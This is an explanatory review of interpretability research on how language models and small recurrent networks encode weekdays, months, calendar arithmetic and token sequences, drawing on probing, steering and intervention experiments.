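To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues took the hidden states at the day's own token and reduced them to their five strongest principal components. They then trained a linear probe P to map these components onto a circle:

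P W h ≈ c(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

Here k is the number of the day and W is the matrix that extracts the five components from the hidden state h. To replace the day with another day k′, they changed the state to

h* = h̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (c(k′) − P W h̄),

where h̄ is the average state over all prompts and P⁺ converts a point on the circle back into the five components. The new state has the new day's two coordinates on the circle and is average in every other respect. The averaging matters because the rest of the state may also identify the old day, and later layers could use that information instead.

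Across 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, the researchers compared the logits of the original answer and the answer for the new day or month. In early layers, setting the two coordinates worked almost as well as replacing the whole state at that token with one from a prompt about the new day. Setting them also usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

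The probe might have fitted a circle specific to these few prompts, so the researchers repeated the test with the weekday plane that their sparse autoencoder had found in ordinary text. With that plane, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 at layer 8 of Mistral, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 had almost no effect.

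Two coordinates are therefore enough for later layers to identify the day in the prompt. This doesn't show that both are necessary, because seven days could also have seven different positions on a line. A further experiment on layer 5 of Mistral gives better evidence that they are. The researchers placed the state at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the top answer for each position. The angle largely determined the answer, so the answers divided the plane roughly into sectors. If later layers used only one linear coordinate, the answers would form parallel stripes. Many of these states are unlike any that an ordinary prompt produces, so the experiment shows how later layers can respond to the plane, not what they usually encounter.

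Engels and colleagues also looked for the models' representation of the answer. In both models it emerged at the last token of the prompt, around layers 20 to 25. At first they saw no circle there, because the hidden state also contained the starting day and the interval. After they used regression to remove everything that either of these could explain separately, what remained in layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle of answers.

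They suggested that the models might calculate by rotation, as small networks trained on addition that wraps around can do. Such a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

"Two days from Monday" would then be a turn of 103 degrees from Monday's position. The interventions on the starting day are compatible with this method but do not test it, because they would succeed in any model whose later layers can decode a day from its angle.

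### Adding first, then finding the month

*Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that Llama 3.1 8B does the calculation by a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

Rotation and ordinary addition would produce different intermediate results. With January numbered 1, "three months after June" gives the sum 9 and "eleven months after October" gives 21, and both answers are September. The two sums are the same point on a circle of twelve months, so a model that rotated along the circle would not distinguish them, while one that added ordinary numbers would keep them apart until it converted the sum into a month.

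To locate the calculation, the researchers first looked for a subspace that represented each variable. Each subspace had at most 16 dimensions, and copying its contents from one prompt to another had to have a predictable effect. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. At the last token, just before the perceptron in layer 18, they could replace the starting point or the interval with at least 93% success for weekdays, months and hours. Just after the perceptron, the success rate for replacing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could replace the answer itself. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore seems to happen in this perceptron.

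They then copied results between calendar questions and ordinary addition.

- **From addition to the calendar.** They copied the result of "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, which should make the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it answers comparable questions correctly without intervention.
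- **From the calendar to addition.** They copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should make the model answer 14. For months, it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, and the intervention never made it output a month.

The second figure counts both 14 and 114 as correct. The researchers suggest that the copied state lacks the hundreds digit because calendar sums never reach 100. Copying a sum of 9 and a sum of 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", copying its state into an addition prompt still produced the right sum in 63% of interventions. This suggests that many of its errors arise when it converts the number to a month.

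The sums lie on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees. Adding the angles for 6 (216 degrees) and 8 (288 degrees) gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees. Both 4 and 14 are at this position, but the circle with period 20 separates them, with 4 at 72 degrees and 14 at 252. So the model may well add angles, but on circles that it also uses for ordinary arithmetic, not on the circle of months.

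A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, performs most of this computation. The researchers selected them because their outputs lie largely in the subspace for the results of ordinary addition. The table gives the model's accuracy with either these neurons or all the others in the layer's perceptron switched off. The calendar questions have intervals of up to one full cycle.

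| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |

Each neuron multiplies two factors that it computes from the state. In the task about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute the first factor mainly from the starting hour and the second mainly from the interval. In one of these neurons, the first factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. It therefore responds strongly to "six hours after 15:00", where the sum is 21 and also leaves a remainder of 1. The output vectors of the neurons for each period add up to a vector that points towards the correct position on that period's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd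 or even. Switching off only these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

The decimal circles may not fully encode the sum. The researchers tried to impose a chosen sum by moving the state to the matching point on each circle, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Even then, the intervention worked for most of the chosen sums on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January". The researchers conclude that these coordinates alone may not fully override what later layers compute.

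Weekdays fit the account less well than months. When the researchers copied the result of a weekday question into an addition prompt, the number was consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. They suspect this is related to weekdays having no standard numbering, but do not claim to understand it.

Llama 3.1's accuracy on month arithmetic is a further argument against rotation. A circle has no first month, so if the model rotated around one, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. Llama 3.1 answered every question correctly when the result stayed within the same year, but only 55% when it passed December. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the intervals ranged up to 24 months and the questions that pass December have longer ones on average. For intervals of up to twelve months, the reported figures imply an accuracy of about 67%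 on questions that pass December. Longer intervals may still explain part of the remaining gap, so the copying experiments are stronger evidence.

### A circle for the input and another for the answer

The two papers are compatible because their interventions target different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, which worked mostly in early layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports a circle at that token, across layers. But at the last token, its probes could not reliably detect a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. The circle of answers in layer 25 of Mistral is similarly late.

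Llama 3.1 uses the first circle to identify the starting day or month. It converts this into a number, adds the interval to that number rather than rotating around the circle, and then arranges the answers in a circle again.

This may not hold for all language models. The study of addition covers only Llama 3.1 8B, while the earlier interventions used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so Mistral might still use rotation. The researchers also did not examine how the model gets from 14 to February, or questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

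The circle at the input and the decimal code in layer 18 are both in intermediate layers, so the log-odds argument does not apply to them. At the input token, P4 fails in addition to P1, because the model is not about to predict a weekday there. The final state must be suitable for the output layer to produce the answer, but Llama 3.1 uses at least two quite different codes before that point.

### Looking for times between the days

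The circle might represent time continuously, with a point between Monday and Tuesday standing for Monday night, or it might consist of seven separate states arranged in a ring. In either case, "one day later" has no single direction, because the closure proof needs only the seven days. The difference matters more for the claim that the circle is an irreducible feature, since seven exact points on a circle count as a mixture. It also matters to anyone steering a model along the circle who expects the points between days to be meaningful.

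Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their circles were mostly discontinuous, with nothing between adjacent days. They therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected its layer 30 states onto the weekday plane. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They took this as evidence that the model can place intermediate times where they would fall on a continuous scale.

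Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The shifts went in the expected directions but were never larger than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the model placed times on a continuous scale centred on noon, 11 p.m. would lie nearly halfway to the next day, a shift of more than 20 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane, and the main direction for clock time was almost perpendicular to it.

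A small shift could still matter if later layers used it, so Gupta and colleagues tested this with an intervention. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the model's average predicted hour. Moving the weekday's state up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed this hour by less than 0.02, or about a minute. They then moved the state the same distance along the part of the difference between "early" and "late" that does not run along the circle. This made the predicted time 1.1 hours later in one direction and 1.8 hours earlier in the other. Moving the state in a random direction had almost no effect.

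The comparison is good evidence that Llama 3.1 encodes the time of day and uses it, but not as a position between weekdays. It does not establish whether the same is true of Mistral, in which Engels and colleagues observed the original shifts. The later paper repeats some of its other tests on Mistral but reports the hour-steering test only for Llama.

### Uncertainty and ordinary text

A point between two days could instead mean that the model is unsure which of them is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences expressing five degrees of certainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the model's state at the final full stop. If points between days represented uncertainty, the state should move gradually along the circle from one day to the other as the wording changed.

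The states instead stayed close to the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the sentence became more balanced between the two. When it was evenly balanced, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day with certainty. For days two apart, this distance fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most states lay along that day's direction and moved outwards again.

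Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for weekdays two or three days apart. For adjacent days, the two groups of states were too close to separate cleanly. The evidence is therefore weakest for pairs like Monday and Tuesday, although a continuous scale would be most natural for them.

This fits Olah's scaling condition, as the cone of weekdays in GPT-2 does. The distance from the centre carries information that a plot of angles alone would not show.

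Gupta and colleagues searched for other concepts between the days using 32,799 short excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Much of the scatter in the states came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days together. Before the researchers removed this shift, the scatter for a single weekday was 0.65 of the circle's radius and neighbouring days were about 0.90 apart, so the states seemed to fill much of the space between the days. When they subtracted each excerpt's average over its seven versions, one for each day, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct groups appeared. If some contexts had instead rotated the days around the circle, the subtraction would not have removed that rotation.

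On Mistral's circle, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday. This does not require a continuous scale either, because "weekend" is a separate word with its own meaning.

### Steps from early layers, smooth changes near the output

The best evidence for a continuous circle comes from steering close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which day falls a given number of days after another and took its states at the last token in layer 28, the fourth layer from the end. They averaged the states for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. As they moved the state along this curve in small steps, probability passed from each day to the next in calendar order. Moving the state in a straight line between two days often made probability jump from one to the other and skip the days between them, which they call "teleportation".

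A second curve runs through the model's average output probabilities for each day. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the states matched the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53. Steering along the first curve also kept the outputs closer to those the model normally produces than steering in a straight line did. For weekdays, the outputs' measured deviation from the output curve was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight-line steering. This comparison is flawed because the straight-line method replaced the whole state, while the curved method changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own state. Part of the difference may therefore not come from the shape of the path.

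The jumps suggest that the answers in layer 28 occupy more than the plane in which the circle is visible. If the days lay in a plane, as in the earlier example of seven unembedding vectors on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would slightly favour Tuesday and Wednesday. If the days were the corners of a simplex, which needs six dimensions, the midpoint would favour Monday and Thursday equally, and the jumps look more like this case.

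Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve in layer 2, at the weekday's own token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," but found a different response. As they moved the state around the curve at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother response. After the change in layer 2, this unevenness grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only at the output.

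Gupta and colleagues got both results on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, so the prompts alone do not explain the disagreement. Steering the weekday's token in layer 2 produced steps, and steering the answer's position in layer 28 produced a smooth change. They also tested where steering could change the answer. At the weekday's token, it worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and failed completely by layer 22. At the last token, it did not work until layer 18, where *Arithmetic in the Wild* places the addition. The early and late circles therefore belong to different stages of the calculation, with the early one holding the starting day and the late one holding the answer.

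### How far the sensitivity tests go

Gupta and colleagues also calculated how strongly a tiny change to the state in layer 2 affects the state in layer 28, at many points on the curve, inside it and outside it. The response was weakest near the seven weekdays, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes. Earlier research had found low sensitivity around states that ordinary text produces, and higher sensitivity elsewhere. This suggests that the model normally uses the states for the seven days but not those in the gaps between them.

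The effect is clear in Llama 3.1 and Mistral but weak in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and it mostly concerns changes along the curve, from one day towards another. For those changes, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves, Mistral 6.7 times and GPT-2 XL 1.3 times. When the researchers combined all directions, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01.

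The researchers treat this evidence with caution. They do not know what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether they reliably mark the states that ordinary text produces. The logits of the weekday names also contribute to the result. These logits change strongly during steering even when the names' probabilities are tiny, and because there are seven names, they could create seven steps by themselves. When the researchers excluded 14 weekday tokens from the output, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The most regular changes occurred in tokens unrelated to weekdays.

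The researchers also constructed the curve between the days by fitting it through seven averages, and a different path between the same points might cross less sensitive regions. The fitted curve would still fail as a scale of time, but a better one might exist. Weekdays are also unusually well suited to separate states, because language has only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, to later work.

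### Why smoothness near the output is weak evidence

A smooth response in late layers is largely what the softmax leads one to expect. In the earlier example of seven unembedding vectors in a plane, let the final state have length 5 and turn from Monday to Tuesday. If θ is the angle from Monday, the log-odds of Tuesday against Monday are

(u_1 − u_0) · h = 4.3 sin(θ − 25.7°).

The log-odds of Tuesday against Monday rise steadily from −1.9 at Monday to 0 halfway and 1.9 at Tuesday, so Tuesday's share of the two days' combined probability rises from 13% to 50% and then to 87%. This calculation doesn't require the model ever to produce a state between the two days in normal use. The output layer assigns smoothly changing log-odds to any smooth path, whether or not the points on it represent a concept.

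Only a few layers separate layer 28 from the output, and Gupta and colleagues argue that changes there affect the logits fairly directly. After layer 2, many nonlinear layers can still suppress small differences near a weekday and amplify those between weekdays. Smooth steering in layer 28 is therefore good evidence about how states near the output determine probabilities, but much weaker evidence that the model represents weekdays as a continuous quantity in earlier layers, where P1 fails.

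The same reasoning applies to a reverse test by Wurgaft and colleagues. They chose a smooth path of output probabilities and searched for states in layer 28 that would produce it. For weekdays, the states they found followed their fitted curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. In the final state, the probabilities of the seven days fix six log-odds and hence up to six coordinates of the state. We should therefore expect some agreement between the path and the curve close to the output, but this reasoning doesn't predict how much.

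Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the arrangement of the answers. They acknowledge that the concepts in their tasks are themselves the outputs, and that they did not test quantities the model uses in intermediate steps. They also found that uncertainty can have its own dimension near the output. In layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B, questions with longer intervals produced separate rings, which together formed a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three rings still moved through the days in order, but the probabilities were more spread out on the rings for longer intervals.

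Close to the output, a point between two days can thus mean that the model divides its probability between them. In the sentences about uncertain flights, a balanced choice appeared as a smaller radius instead, but that experiment used a different kind of prompt. In the calendar questions, the next token is the answer, and the seven weekday names received 74% of the probability on average. At the end of a sentence about a flight, the next token is unlikely to be a weekday, so P4 fails and the log-odds between weekdays have little effect on the prediction. The softmax then creates no particular pressure to represent uncertainty between two days as a point between them.

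## How small recurrent networks store a sequence by magnitude

A network that repeats a sequence has to store every token before it starts its output, but the softmax uses only the first token at that point. P4 therefore fails for all the other tokens, as it does for a weekday at the end of a sentence about a flight. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks on this task and examined how they store these later tokens. The largest networks gave each position its own linear subspace, while the smallest appear to have used the same directions for every position and marked the position by the magnitude of the token's vector. This is called the onion code because the network reads it by removing one layer to reach the next.

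### The repeat task and the gates

Each sequence has one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a special marker, the network has to repeat the tokens in order. It receives each token it generates as its next input, which is called autoregressive feedback. Csordás and colleagues used one million sequences for training and 5,000 others for testing. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 units, where a unit is one number in the hidden state. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without error, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

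The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs. At each step, a GRU computes a proposed new state u_t and mixes it with the old state:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t.

The symbol ⊙ means that the two vectors are multiplied number by number. The update gate z_t has a value between 0 and 1 for each unit, which sets how much of the old value the network overwrites. The proposal is

u_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + b),

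where x_t is the vector of the current token, W, U and b are learned, and a further gate r_t controls how much the old state influences the proposal. The network computes both gates from the current token and the old state.

The update gate determines how strongly each token remains in the state. Suppose, for simplicity, that the proposal depends only on the current token and that all units share one gate value at each step. After three tokens, the first has weight z_1(1 − z_2)(1 − z_3), the second z_2(1 − z_3) and the third z_3. If the gate stays at 0.6, the weights are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.60, so the latest token is the strongest. If the gate instead falls from 1 to 0.29 and then to 0.10, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, so the first token is the strongest and each later one has about 0.4 times the weight of the one before.

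In a 64-unit network, Csordás and colleagues saw this kind of gradual closing, with all the gates moving together. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply, at different positions for different units. Later tokens no longer affect a unit once its gate has closed, so separate groups of units can store separate positions. The small network's gates led the researchers to think it might use magnitude instead.

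### Reading a sequence one layer at a time

To show that such a code can work, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that has no gates. It keeps a running sum of token vectors and multiplies each new vector by a scale, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at every step:

h = x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 0.16 x_3 + …

While answering, the model subtracts the vector of each token it receives back, scaled to the size at which it stored that token. The token vectors and the output layer are learned. All five trained copies repeated every validation sequence correctly.

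In a version with two symbols and three tokens, let the vector for a be (1, 0) and the vector for b be (0, 1), and let the output layer use the two coordinates directly as logits. The sequence "b a b" gives the state (0.4, 1.16), because b contributes 1 from the first position and 0.16 from the third.

| State | Token with the higher logit | What the model subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1.16) | b | 1 × b |
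| (0.4, 0.16) | a | 0.4 × a |
| (0, 0.16) | b | 0.16 × b |

Without feedback, this model would have nothing to subtract. It would stay at (0.4, 1.16) and output b every time.

A decay below 0.5 guarantees that the token to be output next always has the highest logit. The first token's symbol has a coordinate of at least 1. Any other symbol reaches its highest possible coordinate when it fills all the later positions, and even then its coordinate is less than

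γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the decay. This is below 1 whenever γ is below 0.5. For γ = 0.4 it is 0.67. Once the model has subtracted the first token, the same comparison applies to the next one, with every number multiplied by γ. With a decay of 0.6, the sequence "b a a a" would give a the coordinate 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216, or about 1.18, and the model would wrongly start with a. The calculation assumes perpendicular token vectors of equal length. It is also slightly stricter than necessary, because a sequence of limited length has fewer terms to add up.

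### Why a linear probe cannot read the second token

There are eight sequences of three tokens. The table lists them in order of their b-coordinate.

| b-coordinate | Sequence | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a a a | a | a | a |
| 0.16 | a a b | a | a | b |
| 0.4 | a b a | a | b | a |
| 0.56 | a b b | a | b | b |
| 1 | b a a | b | a | a |
| 1.16 | b a b | b | a | b |
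| 1.4 | b b a | b | b | a |
| 1.56 | b b b | b | b | b |

The a-coordinate is always 1.56 minus the b-coordinate, so all eight states lie on one line. A linear probe that decides between a and b can cut this line at only one point. A cut at 0.78 always classifies the first token correctly. For the second token, the answer alternates along the line in blocks of a, b, a, b, so the best single cut gets six of the eight sequences right. For the third token, the best cut gets five. No two sequences share a point, so the state still contains the whole sequence, and a nonlinear function could recover it.

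The softmax uses this state to select the first output token, so P1 holds. The log-odds of b against a are 2 × (b-coordinate) − 1.56, a linear function of the state. P2 and P3 also hold, because the second token has two possible values and changing it from a to b raises these log-odds by 0.8 whatever the other tokens are. That change is irrelevant to the first output and too small to alter it. P4 fails because the model is not yet predicting the second token. After the model subtracts the first token, a threshold of 0.28 identifies the second one perfectly. Each token becomes linearly readable only when the model is about to output it.

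The onion code is more linear than the failure of the probe suggests. The state is a plain sum, and changing the second token from a to b always adds the same vector, 0.4 × (b − a), whatever the context. In that limited sense, the second token even has a concept direction, as in meaning (a). But the first and third tokens use the same direction. If the sequence is "a a a", adding 0.4 × (b − a) turns it into "a b a", while adding 1 × (b − a) turns it into "b a a". A larger amount changes a different token instead of changing the second one more strongly, which violates Olah's scaling condition. It also means that the positions do not have separate subspaces, as (b) requires. (On the weekday circle, by contrast, size reflected certainty, which is closer to intensity.)

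Garg and colleagues would call this linear representation without linear accessibility. Their bounds concern how many dimensions a linear probe needs, but extra dimensions don't help here if the model doesn't use them. The vector for b in the second position is 0.4 times the vector for b in the first, so a linear probe that returns 1 for the first must return 0.4 for the second, rather than 0.

### Single tokens, pairs and layers

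The toy model shows that an onion code can solve the task, but not that a trained GRU uses one. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested three hypotheses by intervening on the hidden state. They changed it at the end of the input, then let the unaltered network produce its answer from there. A test succeeded only if the whole output sequence matched the prediction.

The simplest hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. The researchers trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. For example, they would run the network on "x q y s" and "p m r n", then copy the coordinates for the first and third positions from the state for "p m r n" into the state for "x q y s". If the hypothesis is right, the network then outputs "p q r s".

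They also tested whether the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "p q" and "q r". A network with feedback could use these pairs to look up the token it has just received and output the one stored after it. If a token occurs twice in the sequence, this lookup would not be enough, and the network would need another mechanism. Because most tokens belong to two pairs, replacing one token usually means copying two subspaces.

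To test the onion hypothesis, they added a vector instead of copying one. To replace the token at position j, they computed

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = g γ^j + β j + c.

Here e_old and e_new are vectors for the two tokens, and s_j is the size for position j. The researchers trained the token vectors for this purpose, along with g, γ, β and c, which have separate values for each unit.

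| Share of successful interventions | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At 48 and 64 units, copying subspaces almost never worked, while the onion intervention usually did. Its success depended on the learned magnitudes. With γ and β fixed at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy was only 21%.

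The results support a separate subspace for each token only at 512 and 1,024 units. At 256 units they support a subspace for each pair of tokens, and at 128 units they support this only partly. The paper's introduction lists the 128-unit networks among those with a subspace for each position, but the success rate of 0.01 contradicts this. The perfect scores for pairs in the two largest sizes are not evidence of a pair code, because copying pairs must work wherever copying single tokens does.

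### What changes without feedback

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the input from the state. For comparison, they trained a second set of GRUs that received a blank token instead of feedback at every step of the answer. The table gives the accuracy of each probe on 64-unit networks of both kinds.

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
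| Linear, all positions at once | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer perceptron, all positions at once | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU that does not receive its own answers | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| GRU that receives its own answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The onion probe works like the toy model. It picks a token, subtracts that token's vector, scaled for the current position, and repeats this with what is left.

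For the networks trained with feedback, only the two probes that use their own earlier answers recover the sequence. The information is clearly in the state, but neither a linear map nor a small perceptron can extract it in one pass. Csordás and colleagues describe decoding without feedback as impossible, which is somewhat too strong, because the GRU probe that does not receive its own earlier answers still reaches 0.25. The linear probe had to predict all positions together, so we can't tell from its score of 0.01 how well it could read the first token alone.

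The control networks differ only in their feedback. They have the same 64 units and solve the same task perfectly, yet a linear probe reads most of their states correctly. Interventions support this result, since copying pairs succeeded 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%. The search for subspaces also succeeded on these networks, so its earlier failure at 64 units can't be explained by the method not working on small networks.

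The onion probe scores almost the same with and without feedback, so its success does not show that a network uses an onion code. The probe contains a two-layer network and can presumably fit other codes too. The probes that read all positions at once provide better evidence, because they work on one kind of network and fail on the other.

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to the small size of the hidden state. A network that gives each token at each position its own direction needs 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper gives 300), far more than the state's 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions, used at different magnitudes. The control shows that this explanation is incomplete, because a network with 64 units but no feedback learned a largely linear code. The 270 directions do not have to be perpendicular or even independent. For a single position, a plane would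 in principle be enough to make each of the 30 tokens the most likely, as it is for the seven weekdays. A small state and feedback together seem to favour the onion code, but the experiments don't show why training produces it instead of the linear code that would also fit.

At 48 units, lack of room does become a problem. Control networks of that size did poorly on the task, the linear probe reached only 0.31, and none of the three interventions succeeded more than 24% of the time. It is unclear what these networks do. With feedback, networks of the same size repeated 95% of sequences, so the onion code may be useful when a network is too small for a linear one.

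In the 256-unit networks with feedback, a linear probe recovered the sequences with an accuracy of 0.89, but copying single-token subspaces worked only 18% of the time. Being able to read a token with a linear probe therefore does not mean that the token can be changed separately. A pair code would explain both results. A probe can add up the evidence for "q" over all the pairs that begin with it, but replacing "q" in one pair leaves the old token in the neighbouring pair, which makes the state inconsistent.

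### How far the onion intervention can be trusted

The onion intervention also succeeds 95% of the time at 512 units and 94% at 1,024, where the networks have a separate subspace for each token, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses size instead of direction. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the gates of the large networks. Those gates also close in sequence, though more sharply, and a mix of decays across units can approximate a sharp closing.

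Each unit in the small networks has its own decay, so s_j is a vector rather than a single number, and multiplying by it can turn a token's vector as well as shrink it. For example, if a token has the vector (1, 1) and the two units have decays of 0.4 and 0.8, its vectors in three successive positions are (1, 1), (0.4, 0.8) and (0.16, 0.64). The vector shrinks and turns from 45 degrees to 63 and then to 76. The formula thus permits something between an onion, in which all positions share a direction, and a code in which each position has its own direction. The failure of the linear probe suggests that the positions overlap heavily in the 64-unit networks, but not that their directions are identical.

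Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any invertible map, including a nonlinear one, to translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables. In one of their experiments, such a map achieved perfect intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. A successful intervention is therefore informative only if the map is restricted in advance.

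The onion intervention is restricted to 30 token vectors and four vectors that determine the sizes, which is 2,176 numbers for a 64-unit network. The rotation used to search for subspaces has 2,016 free parameters, plus the assignment of coordinates to positions, so the onion intervention's success in the small networks was not due to having far more freedom to fit. But it also succeeded in the large networks, where another description fits at least as well, and this is a mild version of the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. The case for the onion code rests on the combination of the gradual closing of the gates, the failed searches for subspaces, the failed probes and the control without feedback.

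### Why the code may not suit larger tasks

An onion code only gives access to tokens in a fixed order. To read the fifth token, a network has to remove the four before it. The network can also read backwards if the latest token is the largest, as with the gate that stayed at 0.6. Fixed-order access is enough to repeat a sequence, but a language model may have to retrieve any earlier word at any time. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the code cannot serve as general storage and that its usefulness for realistic tasks is unclear.

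Numerical precision sets another limit. With a decay of 0.4, the ninth token has a size of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If the first token has set a coordinate to 1, adding 0.0007 leaves it unchanged. The GRUs nevertheless learned the code easily at this precision, perhaps because many units store versions of the same information with different rounding errors. Nobody has established how long a sequence they could hold.

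The GRUs stopped relying on the onion code as they grew, which is the most direct reason to doubt that it matters in large models. Csordás and colleagues reply that size should be judged relative to the task, and that a large language model has to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream. This is a reason to look for onion codes in language models, but it does not show that those models are under similar pressure to use them. A transformer may be under less pressure than a GRU because its attention gives it access to earlier tokens. The onion code in tiny GRUs refutes the strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, but it is little evidence against the claim that most features of language models are linear.

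### A spiral in an LSTM

The closest later test confirms the role of size but finds that direction also changes with position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. The network is an LSTM, a relative of the GRU that carries two vectors from step to step, each with 128 units. The cell state serves as its memory, and the output layer reads the second vector, which the network computes from the cell state. The network had learned the 30,000 most frequent English words, using an alphabet of 42 phonemes.

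To measure what each phoneme adds, the researchers subtracted the state before it from the state after it. The difference was largest for the first phoneme of a word and shrank with position, as in an onion. In three untrained networks of the same design, its size stayed about the same across positions, so training caused the decay. A given phoneme added vectors in similar directions at neighbouring positions but in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones, whereas in an exact onion the direction would be the same at every position.

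The surrounding phonemes could have caused this change of direction, so Momeni and colleagues tested this by intervention. They compared the formula of Csordás and colleagues with a "spiral", in which the added vector shrinks with position and turns by a fixed angle at every step. The angle can differ between pairs of coordinates. Neither formula uses information about the surrounding phonemes. The table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the intended word after the researchers replaced one phoneme.

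| Change | A subspace for each position | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to invented word | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Invented word to real word | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Real word to real word | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The spiral does better when the result is an invented word, mostly from the fourth phoneme onwards. At those positions the sizes are so small that they are hard to tell apart, and the rotation gives the network another way to distinguish them. The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage. Adding a rotation to a purely decaying size raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding one to the onion formula lowered it from 0.65 to 0.62, possibly because that formula already allows the direction to drift.

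When both words are real, onion and spiral perform almost equally well, and even copying subspaces works more than half the time. The English patterns the network learned may compensate for an inexact change by pulling the output towards a familiar word. Consistent with this, the spiral's accuracy on invented words rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after excluding those with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words. The original GRU experiments used random sequences, which have no such patterns to compensate for an inexact change.

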